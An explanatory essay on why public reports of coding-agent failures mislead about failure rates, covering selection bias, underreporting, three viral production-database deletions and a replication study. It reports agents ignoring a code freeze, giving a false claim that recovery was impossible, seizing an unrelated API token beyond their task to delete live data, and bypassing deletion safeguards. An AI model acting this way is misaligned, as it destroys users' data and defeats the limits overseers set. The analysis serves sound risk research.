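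Suppose 100 teams let agents deploy straight to production and ship faster as a result, but ten of them lose customer data and stop letting agents deploy. A year later, a conference speaker who asks the teams that still do it will find 90 fast teams and no disasters. The practice will look better than it is, and the speaker won't know by how much.

Denrell thinks missing data is only part of the problem. Even when people know as much about failures as successes, they call the same decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not. A team lead who turned off approval prompts could get either description, depending on what the agent did next.

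People who quit after a bad outcome tend to be too pessimistic, and they stay that way because they get no further evidence. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

A simple example shows both errors. Suppose an agent fails at one task in ten, and every developer tries it on up to ten tasks but quits after the first failure. About 65% will quit. The agent's failure rate in their records will average 36%, because many of them quit after only one or two tasks. The other 35% will finish all ten tasks without a failure. If people judge only by their own records, the quitters will overestimate the agent's failure rate more than threefold on average, and the remaining users will think it never fails.

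The remaining users will probably find out that they are wrong, because they will keep giving the agent tasks, but the users who quit won't find out. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to people who don't quit but only use an option less once they think it is worse.

Severe failures are so rare that even developers who keep using agents may never learn how often they happen. If the true rate is one in 10,000 sessions, a developer who loses a database in session 500 and then stops using agents has experienced a rate of one in 500, which is twenty times higher.

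Some evidence for the hot-stove effect comes from outside the laboratory. The research summary *Hot Stove Effect* describes a study in which chief executives and finance chiefs who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. It also points out that other people can break the pattern, for instance when a boss tells someone to do something they would have avoided.

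That is common with coding agents. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents complained that AI was adding more work than it saved, and added, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." In a small industrial trial described in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers' average desire to use AI fell from 4.5 to 3.75 after a disappointing first day, on a scale where 3 was neutral. They didn't reject the agent, and they got more evidence on the trial's second day, whether or not they would have sought it.

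Quitting can also be the right choice. Denrell and March note that anything that stops people from giving up too early on good options also makes them persist longer with bad ones. A firm that can't risk losing its database a second time may be right to stop, even if it greatly overestimates the risk.

Nobody knows how many developers have stopped using agents after a severe failure. Huang and colleagues mention people who tried coding with agents and found that it "didn't work out so well", but only as an anecdote.

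### Who notices, who may speak and who bothers

Some failures go unreported because nobody recognizes them. In a 2026 survey by HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, 31% of organizations did not know whether they had experienced an AI security breach in the past year. Even AI companies can miss incidents in their own records. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Anthropic's first scan for incidents involving its agents missed one of four incidents.

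*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of odd AI behavior that users had posted on X, notes that developers inside companies may be unable to share transcripts because of confidentiality. Some companies also keep quiet for fear of a backlash. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% of respondents admitted withholding a breach report for this reason, though 85% supported mandatory disclosure. HiddenLayer benefits if people worry about hidden breaches, and most of these breaches probably weren't agent accidents. Still, respondents had little reason to make a false admission.

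The last filter is the effort of posting. Most people don't post about their experiences, and how much trouble they had affects whether they do. The best measurements come from the rare coin market on eBay. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 auctions from 2002. After each auction, the buyer and seller could rate each other or stay silent. About 99% of the ratings were positive.

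Dellarocas and Wood used the silences to estimate what the ratings left out. When both sides rated a sale, the researchers could see how it had gone for each. When only one did, they could see half of the outcome. By assuming that people who posted told the truth, and by comparing how often each combination of ratings and silence occurred, they could estimate how many sales had gone badly and how often people reported each kind of outcome. These are the results for buyers:

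| Buyer's experience | Estimated share of sales | Chance of posting a rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied | 81.5% | 82% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 17.4% | 2% |
| Very dissatisfied | 1.1% | 41% |

So almost one buyer in five was unhappy, although the ratings suggested one in a hundred. Mildly disappointed buyers almost never posted ratings. Very dissatisfied buyers posted more often, at about half the rate of satisfied ones, but that estimate rests on little data, and the true figure could be anywhere from 22% to 77%.

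An eBay buyer might fear a bad rating in return, whereas a developer posting about agents might fear looking incompetent or enjoy the attention a disaster story brings. The eBay figures can't be applied to agents, but a similar pattern is plausible, in which small annoyances go unmentioned while a few serious failures become widely known.

### The selection formula

The effect of all these filters depends on three numbers. Let p be the true share of users who have had a failure, f the chance that a user with a failure tells others about it, and s the chance that a user without one tells others that things went well. Then

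share of failures among accounts = p·f / (p·f + (1 − p)·s)

The numerator is the share of all users who have had a failure and tell others about it, and the denominator is the share who tell others about any experience.

Suppose that 10% of users have had a failure, and that 2% of the others post about their success. Suppose also that 80% of those with a failure notice it, and that half of those who notice are free to talk about it. If 2.5% of those who are free to talk do so, then f, the share of users with a failure who talk about it, is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.025, or 1%. If half of them do, f is 20%.

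| Chance that a failure is told (f) | Share of failures among accounts |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 20% | 53% |

In the first row, the accounts make the agents look half as dangerous as they are, and in the last row they make the same agents look about five times as dangerous as they are. The accounts are accurate only when people are as likely to recount a failure as a success.

The formula is simpler in odds: the odds of failure among the accounts are the true odds multiplied by f/s. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9, and when f is ten times s, the odds among the accounts are 10 to 9. So a developer can't work out the true rate from the accounts without knowing f/s, and reading more accounts that have passed through the same filters neither reveals f/s nor reduces the bias. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of public reports of agent failures, also warns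 against mistaking selected disclosures for failure rates in use.

The distortion can be much greater if the accounts are about single sessions, because almost nobody posts about an uneventful one. Suppose one session in 10,000 ends in a severe failure. If people tell others about 20% of those failures and one in 100,000 of the other sessions, two-thirds of the accounts will be about severe failures.

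### How many incidents stay hidden

No study has measured f or s for severe agent failures. The closest evidence comes from computer crime, especially ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. Like a deleted database, an attack can stop a business from working, and it embarrasses the victim.

FBI agents spent seven months inside the systems of the ransomware group Hive, which gave them a nearly complete list of its victims. The bureau's director estimated that only about 20% of those victims had reported a problem to law enforcement in that time. In *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (Axios, 2023), former agents and officials said this share was much higher than they had expected. Victims often didn't report attacks because they feared lawsuits or leaks, or were too busy keeping the business running to think of calling anyone.

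Where there is no such list, researchers can compare several incomplete ones. If police records contain 40% of the victims on an independent list, the police probably know about 40% of all victims. In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) applied a more elaborate version of this method to Dutch police records, the clients of a firm that helps companies recover, and the websites where attackers name victims who don't pay. They estimated 138 attacks on large companies and 219 on medium-sized ones from 2019 to 2022. They gave reporting rates of 41.4% and 40.2%, which seem to count attacks on any of the three lists. Police records alone contained 48 and 75 of the attacks, or about 35% and 34%.

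Even these figures depend on how the lists are related. Of the 21 medium-sized companies named on the attackers' websites, 14 were in police records. That two-thirds share probably overstates how often victims report, because a company whose stolen data is already public has less to lose by going to the police.

Smaller businesses seem to report less. In *To report or not to report*, Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2025) surveyed Dutch freelancers and owners of small and medium-sized firms. About 92% of the 2,496 who had never had a ransomware attack said they would contact the police after one, but about 18% of the 189 who had been attacked did so. Many of the other victims had solved the problem themselves or with someone's help, or thought the police would do nothing. If asked, developers would probably also overstate how likely they are to disclose a severe failure.

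Mandatory reporting doesn't guarantee a full count either. In *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) used freedom of information requests to find 30 cyber incidents that operators of essential services and digital providers had reported under the regulations in 2024. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted 89 significant or highly significant incidents in its own reporting year. The two counts cover different periods and probably different organizations, so 30 out of 89 is not a reporting rate, but the gap is large enough that Ali and Hicks doubt the rules capture most serious attacks.

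An incident reported to the police may still not become public. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public. Even if that figure applied to agent failures, the public record wouldn't necessarily make agents look safer than they are, because most successes could also go unreported. If p is 10%, s is 2% and f is 3%, failures make up 14% of the public accounts, slightly more than the true rate of 10%.

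### What the formula does to familiar sources

Vendors' customer stories have an f close to zero, because a vendor has no reason to advertise a customer's disaster. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, presents three companies that are happy with Claude Code's auto mode. One engineer at Gusto had started 2,425 sessions since December, and the article mentions no severe failure in them. If Anthropic would have picked someone else after a disaster, a clean record was certain from the start and is no evidence about the failure rate. The rule of three would put the upper limit on that rate at about one in 800 sessions, but it assumes that the record would have been counted however it turned out.

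The article is more useful on precautions. Another Gusto engineer turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Engineers at the driverless car company Nuro block recursive deletes outright. A reader who shared their enthusiasm but skipped the precautions would be taking a different risk from these engineers.

Surveys of current users, such as the one by Wu and colleagues, miss everyone who has quit. If ten developers in 100 have a severe failure and five of them stop using agents, a later survey of users will find five failures among 95 people, or about 5%. If all ten stop, it will find none. If employers required developers to use agents, more of the ten would stay in the sample.

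Company postmortems, the reports engineers write after something breaks, have the opposite problem. Nobody writes one about a day when nothing broke, so s is zero and the formula gives 100% whatever the true rate is. Postmortems can explain how a failure happened, but even fifty of them can't show how often failures happen. The company also chooses what to include, because whoever operates an agent controls the record, the labels and the timing, as *Deviant Machines* points out.

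A failure that ends in a confidential settlement may leave no public trace, and it is unknown how many agent failures end this way. Financial filings don't supply the missing information. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to US regulators. When a company hadn't mentioned an incident's risks, the paper could not determine whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had kept the cost quiet.

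Following one source over time can help, because a filter that stays the same affects every year equally. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, prefer trends to absolute counts partly for this reason. But the filters for agents are probably changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public interest in AI brings more reports, while individual incidents may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. Suppose the share of users with a failure falls from 10% to 5% while the chance of telling one rises from 1% to 4%, with s still at 2%. The failure rate halves, but the share of failures among the accounts rises from about 5% to almost 10%.

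## What a widely shared incident report shows

Few failures get past all these filters, and fewer still make international news. Three that did were deletions of production databases by Replit's agent at SaaStr in July 2025, Claude Code at DataTalks.Club in February 2026, and Cursor at PocketOS two months later. In each case someone directly involved published a detailed account, so readers can compare the events with the versions that spread.

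### Replit and SaaStr

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app for it with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from a user's descriptions. The agent could change live data because Replit apps then used one database for both development and the live app. SaaStr later wrote that it had never occurred to anyone there that the preview and the live app shared a database.

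After nine days of work, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted 1,206 records of executives and almost 1,200 company profiles. It then told him the deletion was irreversible. Lemkin seems to have believed this, but as The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr got its data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and offered a refund, according to SFist (2025). Within days Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones.

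The agent's reasons are still disputed. SaaStr says it "panicked" when some queries came back empty, and then lied. But SaaStr also says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which could explain the false claim about rollback without any intent to deceive. Fortune (2025) called the freeze "a protective measure intended to prevent any changes to production systems", but SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce one, so it was only an instruction that the agent could ignore.

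### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. His post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), begins with his attempt to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a record of it in a "state file". Claude advised him to keep that website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

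Grigorev had just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building everything again. He noticed, stopped it, and asked Claude Code to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. It then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent run the command.

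The command deleted the database, the network around it and the automatic backups, and with them two and a half years of students' homework and projects. One table had 1,943,200 rows. The backups no longer appeared in his Amazon console, but support staff found one on their side and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

These facts are undisputed, but accounts describe them differently. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Tom's Hardware presented the incident as an example of improper supervision. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* describes a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault", and he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

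### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem during a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the company's software. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then searched for an API token, a key that lets a program act on an account. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

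The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited, so that "every token is effectively root", and that Railway had stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so both were gone. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees about the command but corrects both points:

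- **The token.** Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. This one had access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token made the broad kind the easiest to get. Crane's complaint still has some force, because these limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live site's data.
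- **The backups.** They only looked unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps separate copies offsite in case of disasters. It recovered all the data.

Deletions made through Railway's website already had a 48-hour grace period, but the older route the agent used had none until Railway added one that week.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive connected with Crane. By then the outage had lasted more than 30 hours. It remains unclear which copy Railway restored, and the two companies still describe the cause differently. Railway's chief executive spoke of a "rogue customer AI", while Crane mainly blamed Railway and Cursor. Crane did admit to one mistake, "having a production key on our computer", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026).

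Crane wrote his post before the data was recovered, and it had over 6.8 million views within a week. Many later accounts repeated its dramatic details but barely mentioned the recovery or left it out. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) put the agent's apology in the headline, gave the recovery one sentence near the end, and didn't mention the token. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in a catalog of incidents, lists "significant data loss" but not the recovery. Two months after the event, ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), written for accountants, quoted the apology at length but left out the token, the backups and the recovery. By contrast, PC Gamer mentioned the recovery in its second paragraph. Tom's Hardware covered it in a separate story, which readers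 of its first story may never have seen.

In all three incidents, the owner recovered the data by a method they hadn't known about or couldn't use themselves. Someone who remembers only the deletions will overestimate how often such losses are permanent. But these owners may have been unusually lucky, since Grigorev paid for faster support and millions of people read Crane's complaint. A developer without either advantage might have waited longer or lost the data permanently.

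### How stories change the sense of risk

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. In an experiment they published in 1973, people heard a list of 39 names, for example 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of the 99 participants, 80 wrongly thought the list had more names of the sex with the famous names. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues reported a similar error about causes of death. Americans thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed roughly 15 times as many.

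The PocketOS story could well raise people's estimates of the risk, because a database disappearing in nine seconds is easier to remember than a thousand sessions of fixing tests. The effect might be smaller than one would expect from the headlines. Thorsten Pachur and colleagues found in 2012 that the cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances best predicted their judgments of risk. A colleague losing a database may therefore affect a developer's estimate more than a stranger's report with 6.8 million views.

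The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described in 1999 how such judgments spread. In an availability cascade, repeating a claim makes it easier to recall and so more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. Some people take others' alarm as evidence, and some who have doubts keep quiet to protect their reputations. Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, where they argued that public alarm in the late 1970s was far greater than the evidence of harm to health justified. They also accepted that a cascade can draw attention to a real danger that people have neglected.

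A 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik and colleagues comes closer than case histories to showing what would happen without a cascade. More than 14,000 people listened to unknown songs on a website, and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. The researchers ran eight separate copies of the version with visible counts. Popular songs became more popular when people could see the counts, and different songs became hits in different copies. If incident stories spread in the same way, which incidents become famous depends partly on luck. A cascade could also reassure people, for example in a company where everyone praises agents and nobody wants to voice doubts.

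Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader idea in 1988, the social amplification of risk. They compared journalists, experts, officials and friends to amplifiers that can strengthen or weaken a signal about danger. The public response then has its own effects, such as lost sales or new laws, which may be out of proportion to the original harm. For example, a radiation accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987 killed four people, and more than 100,000 queued to be checked for contamination.

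Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2015. They gave people balanced information about a controversial antibacterial chemical and had them pass it on in conversation, along chains of ten. The message became shorter and less accurate at each step, and people tended to reshape it to fit their existing views. The retellings of the PocketOS incident lost details in much the same way.

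None of this work concerned coding agents, and no published study appears to have measured how a viral incident changes developers' estimates. A higher estimate might not make developers more careful, since in Wu and colleagues' survey, those who knew of incidents reported giving approval without close review more often.

### The agent's confession

The most quoted part of the PocketOS story is what the agent wrote when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. "I violated every principle I was given", it wrote, and it listed its failures. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* used the line as its headline. Five months later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported another deletion in *'I broke something'*, again with an apology in the headline. Such apologies spread easily because they are short, need no technical knowledge, and give the story a culprit that confesses.

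The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it chose the command, though Crane presented it as proof, "the agent on the record, in writing". A language model produces such an explanation after the event, from a conversation that by then includes the damage and an angry question. It may have no reliable access to what led to its choice of command. In a 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always (A). The models then often wrongly chose (A) on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

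Most retellings of the PocketOS text missed that the agent confessed to breaking a rule that, read literally, didn't cover its action. The rule it quoted was against "destructive/irreversible git commands", meaning commands for managing versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command. The agent had still plainly done something nobody asked for.

Agents can also err in the other direction. SaaStr's agent said recovery was impossible, which nearly stopped the company from trying. The command itself is better evidence in the PocketOS case, because Crane and Railway published the same text while disagreeing about most other things.

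### Rebuilding the incidents

People who report an incident usually blame something, such as a shared database. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested such claims by rebuilding the incidents and running current models on them. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents for most of the work. It found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem or the victim's own account.

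The sources confirmed 168 records as written and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, date or model name. They contradicted two, and seven remained unconfirmed. In one of the two contradicted cases, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent wiping a finished season, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. False stories seem rare in this collection, though 30% of the records had a detail wrong. Confirmation means only that a record agreed with the best source. In the first days after the PocketOS deletion, that source would have been Crane's post, which was wrong about the backups.

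The researchers then built offline copies of 96 incidents, some in more than one version, for a total of 108 replications. Each has an incident condition, which contains the hazard that the report blames, and nearly all have a matched control, which keeps the task and removes only the hazard. In the Replit replication, a user asks the agent to fix a search feature during a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. A program inspects the data afterwards to decide whether harm occurred, and ignores what the agent says about it. The researchers measure

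effect of the hazard = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

Because they add or remove the hazard themselves, the difference can't come from, say, careless teams having both shared databases and bad habits.

Five models each ran three times in every condition:

| Model | Harm with the hazard | Harm with the hazard, no attacker | Harm in controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 0% |
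| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 0% |

(The zeros are rounded. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, did harm in one of 549 control sessions.)

This is good evidence that the blamed hazards are dangerous. It also suggests that malice is not the main problem. In 62 of the collection's 72 incidents that harmed someone outside a test, there was no attacker, and the agent ran into an ordinary hazard while doing its job.

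The agent often didn't recognize the hazard. A judge model reviewed 164 harmful sessions and found that the agent had seen signs of the danger beforehand in 64 of them but had not named it in any. In replications that a model had repeatedly failed, the researchers added a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would drop the live database. The share of sessions that ended in harm fell to one in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. With an irrelevant note of the same length, the share stayed between 83% and 98%.

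Results varied widely between incidents, which the averages don't show. All five models did harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. Wang and colleagues' headline figure is that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications. That includes 23 in which only older or weaker models repeated it and 16 that needed later changes, such as more turns or a missing product detail. In the main runs, the current models reproduced the harm in 57 of 108, or 53%.

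The famous incidents are among the harder ones to repeat. The five models together wiped the Replit records in about half of their sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna never did in 60 further attempts. The finished products, Codex and Claude Code, each stopped to ask for permission in all three attempts. Neither repeated the Terraform deletion in three attempts, although three runs without a deletion rule out only rates above 63%. But both products failed every time in a less famous case. In that case, the agent copies files whose contents are stored in iCloud, gets empty placeholders, and deletes the originals. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model tested on 63 of the replications, did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set.

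Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably over-represents incidents that people like to write about. Their replications are simulations, and reports seldom include the model version, the instructions or the earlier conversation, so the builders had to supply these details themselves. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original replications, the two versions agreed in only six cases on whether the harm recurred. Seven replications also had flawed controls.

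In the Replit case, SaaStr wrote that its agent ran destructive commands after seeing empty query results, whereas the agent in the replication wipes the data by running tests. So the experiment can't confirm what happened that day in July, though it supports the claim that sharing a live database with an agent's development work is dangerous. Failing to reproduce an incident also doesn't show that the report was false.

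### From a hazard to a base rate

A reader could easily take "18% to 33%" as the chance that an agent will do something terrible. It is the chance of harm given the hazard, and most sessions don't contain one of these hazards. The base rate also depends on how often they occur:

rate of harm from the hazard = P(hazard) × P(harm given the hazard)

Suppose that an agent does harm in 25% of sessions with a hazard, and that one session in 1,000 has one. The rate is then 0.25 × 1/1,000, or one in 4,000. Changing only the frequency of the hazard changes the answer enormously:

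| Sessions with the hazard | Rate of harm | Chance of harm in 1,000 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 40 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 0.25% |

ROGUE-AI can't show which row is right, because it deliberately placed the hazard in every incident session. Its control rates of up to 1% aren't reliable estimates of harm in ordinary sessions either, since the controls still contain the unusual task that led to trouble, and most of the harm in them came from two shopping replications.

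The hazard in this formula is also much narrower than access to a live database, because in the replications the ordinary way of doing the task leads to the danger. At the invented company, agents with live access caused a severe failure in nine of 10,000 sessions, or 0.09%. If agents fail in a quarter of the sessions that contain this hazard, nine failures imply about 36 such sessions. Someone who gives an agent live access every day has good reason to worry, but not to expect a severe failure in one session out of four.

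### User error or a typical case?

Many developers respond to these stories by blaming the victim. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user replied that people should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The same deletion is described in the one-line summary of Fadilpašić's article as "a classic case of FAFO", slang for learning the hard way.

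They have a point, because harm almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed the hazard. A developer whose agent really can't reach a live database has much less reason to fear an incident like Crane's. But developers need to know their own setup to be reassured by this. Crane knew he had a token but didn't know what it could do, and Lemkin didn't know that his databases were shared. Grigorev's incident happened even though he knew Terraform well enough to teach it. Deciding who was at fault also doesn't change the base rate, because people who use agents will keep leaving keys in files.

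The opposite mistake is to treat the story as typical. Crane called the failure "not only possible but inevitable" and listed earlier cases involving Cursor, but the list doesn't show how many sessions ran without a failure. If developers ran 100 million sessions in a year, Ana's rate of one severe failure in 1,000 sessions would produce 100,000 failures, and Ben's rate of one in a million would produce 100. If each failure had a 5% chance of going viral, even Ben should be more than 99% sure of seeing at least one viral story. Seeing one therefore gives him almost no reason to move towards Ana's estimate.

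A viral report can show that a failure is possible. If logs, the other company involved or a controlled replication support it, it can also show how the failure happens, which is the useful part. It can't show how often such failures occur, whether a reader's own setup contains the same hazard, or whether a current model would still make the mistake. Crane told ABC News that he would go on using AI every day. Readers of his post can spend a few minutes searching their own files for a key that could delete live data, and any they find is worth removing whether Ana or Ben is right.

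## What has been counted so far

Turning stories like Crane's into a rate requires counting both the failures and the sessions they came from. Several groups have counted one or the other, and their published percentages run from under 1% to over 50%. None of them is the chance that a session ends in a severe failure. What each one measures depends on what the researchers counted, what they divided it by, and who chose the sample.

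### Catalogs of incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* searched 17 kinds of public source, including security advisories, court records and the press, for agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Merging duplicates left 487 records. In 336 of these, a generative AI system, such as a coding agent, took the action itself. Somebody suffered real harm in 81 of those 336, or 24%.

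The registry's 336 events are only those that were published. It has no record of the sessions in which nothing happened, so the 24% figure doesn't measure how often agents do harm. Nor does it measure the chance that a given malfunction hurts someone, because it depends heavily on how events become public. The full catalog has 92 safety failures, meaning events with no attacker, and 87 of them harmed someone. It also has 199 responsible disclosures, in which somebody reports a security flaw so that the vendor can fix it, and only two of those involved harm. People rarely publish an accident that hurt nobody, whereas they make responsible disclosures to get flaws fixed before anyone is harmed.

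The 24% therefore depends on the mix of records. If security researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, it would fall to 19% without agents becoming any safer. Johann Rehberger's blog is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved harm. Without them, the share would be 31%.

The registry's figures on autonomy are weak evidence that permission prompts reduce harm. The share of records with harm is 54% for fully autonomous agents and 8% for agents that had to ask for approval, but the second group has only 25 records. Of those, 23 are disclosures or research demonstrations, and the other two are real events in which the agent did harm.

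Only 38 of the registry's 92 safety failures are relevant to a developer worried about accidents. The others include 44 that involved physical machines running on other kinds of AI and ten in which the agent didn't take the action itself. Of the 38 relevant failures, 34 harmed someone. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in the subject, but the researchers are firm that no count in the registry is an estimate of how often agents fail.

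Zhong and colleagues focused on damage to files, using 290 reports from the two years to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report bugs. Confirmed harm appears in 158 reports, while 49 describe an attack that somebody had shown to work and 83 describe a flaw with no demonstrated effect. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Copilot for 28, but these counts don't measure how dangerous each tool is, because Claude Code may have more users, or users who are more inclined to report bugs.

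Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent loss and another 29% described a recovery that took substantial effort. By contrast, Tang and colleagues found 1,372 episodes in session logs in which an agent damaged something, and the damage was hard to reverse in only 11 (0.8%). Definitions explain part of the gap, since the log study counts a broken build as damage, while one would be unlikely to appear in a collection of reports about lost and leaked files. Selection probably explains much of the rest, since few people write a bug report about a file they quickly restored.

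For *Scheming in the wild*, researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched X for posts that contained AI terms, words suggesting misbehavior, and a screenshot or a link to a conversation. They collected 183,420 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026, scored them out of nine for evidence of scheming or related behavior, and kept those that scored five or more. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents.

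Some of the 698 were destructive, including cases where an agent bypassed a safeguard against deleting files. But an agent lying to its user could also count, even if it damaged nothing. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%. That figure depends on the search terms, because broader terms would have brought in more irrelevant posts and lowered it.

The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so more discussion doesn't fully explain the increase. But the number of agents in use was also growing quickly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* mentions that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. Incidents per session may therefore have risen, stayed level or fallen.

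The think tank has kept counting since then through its Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases in July, almost twice June's number. Eastern Eye gave a total of more than 1,600 for 2026, mostly posted by software developers, and noted that the observatory considers this an underestimate because it finds only what people post. Even if incidents are undercounted, the risk per session isn't necessarily high.

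Adding the catalogs together wouldn't help much either, because they overlap. A famous deletion can appear in all of them, and some catalogs build on others. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, relabels records from the AI Incident Database.

### Vendors' usage data

Vendors' data ought to be much better for this purpose, because vendors can also see the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Two of Anthropic's published figures could be mistaken for failure rates.

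The earlier count comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, and had Claude label them. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

An irreversible action is usually not a failure. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer, which may be what the user asked for. If 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, a session of 110 tool calls, the average in SWE-chat, would include nearly one irreversible action. If those were all severe failures, a developer running 1,000 sessions a year would have about 880 of them.

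Converting this figure to a failure rate requires knowing what fraction of the irreversible actions were unrequested and seriously harmful. If the fraction were one in 100, there would be a severe failure roughly every 114 sessions, or every 11,400 if it were one in 10,000. Anthropic didn't estimate this fraction, and the data would make it hard to estimate. The company can't reliably join separate API requests into sessions, and some of the actions may have been simulated. Claude also had to judge reversibility from limited context. For example, whether a deleted table can be recovered depends on the backups, which a tool call may not show.

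Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious unrequested harm. A model graded the sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The rate among all sessions has two parts:

P(harm) = P(flagged) × P(harm given flagged) + P(not flagged) × P(harm given not flagged)

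Anthropic published only P(harm given flagged). Without the other quantities, it's impossible to say how common harm was in either mode, or even which mode had more of it. Suppose the pipeline flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto mode sessions in 1,000, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and give it more to react to. Then 100,000 manual sessions would include 100 flagged ones and about 6.3 with serious harm. The same number of auto mode sessions would include 300 flagged ones and about 7.2 with serious harm. Auto mode would come out slightly worse, despite the lower percentage. (This ignores any harm that the pipeline missed.)

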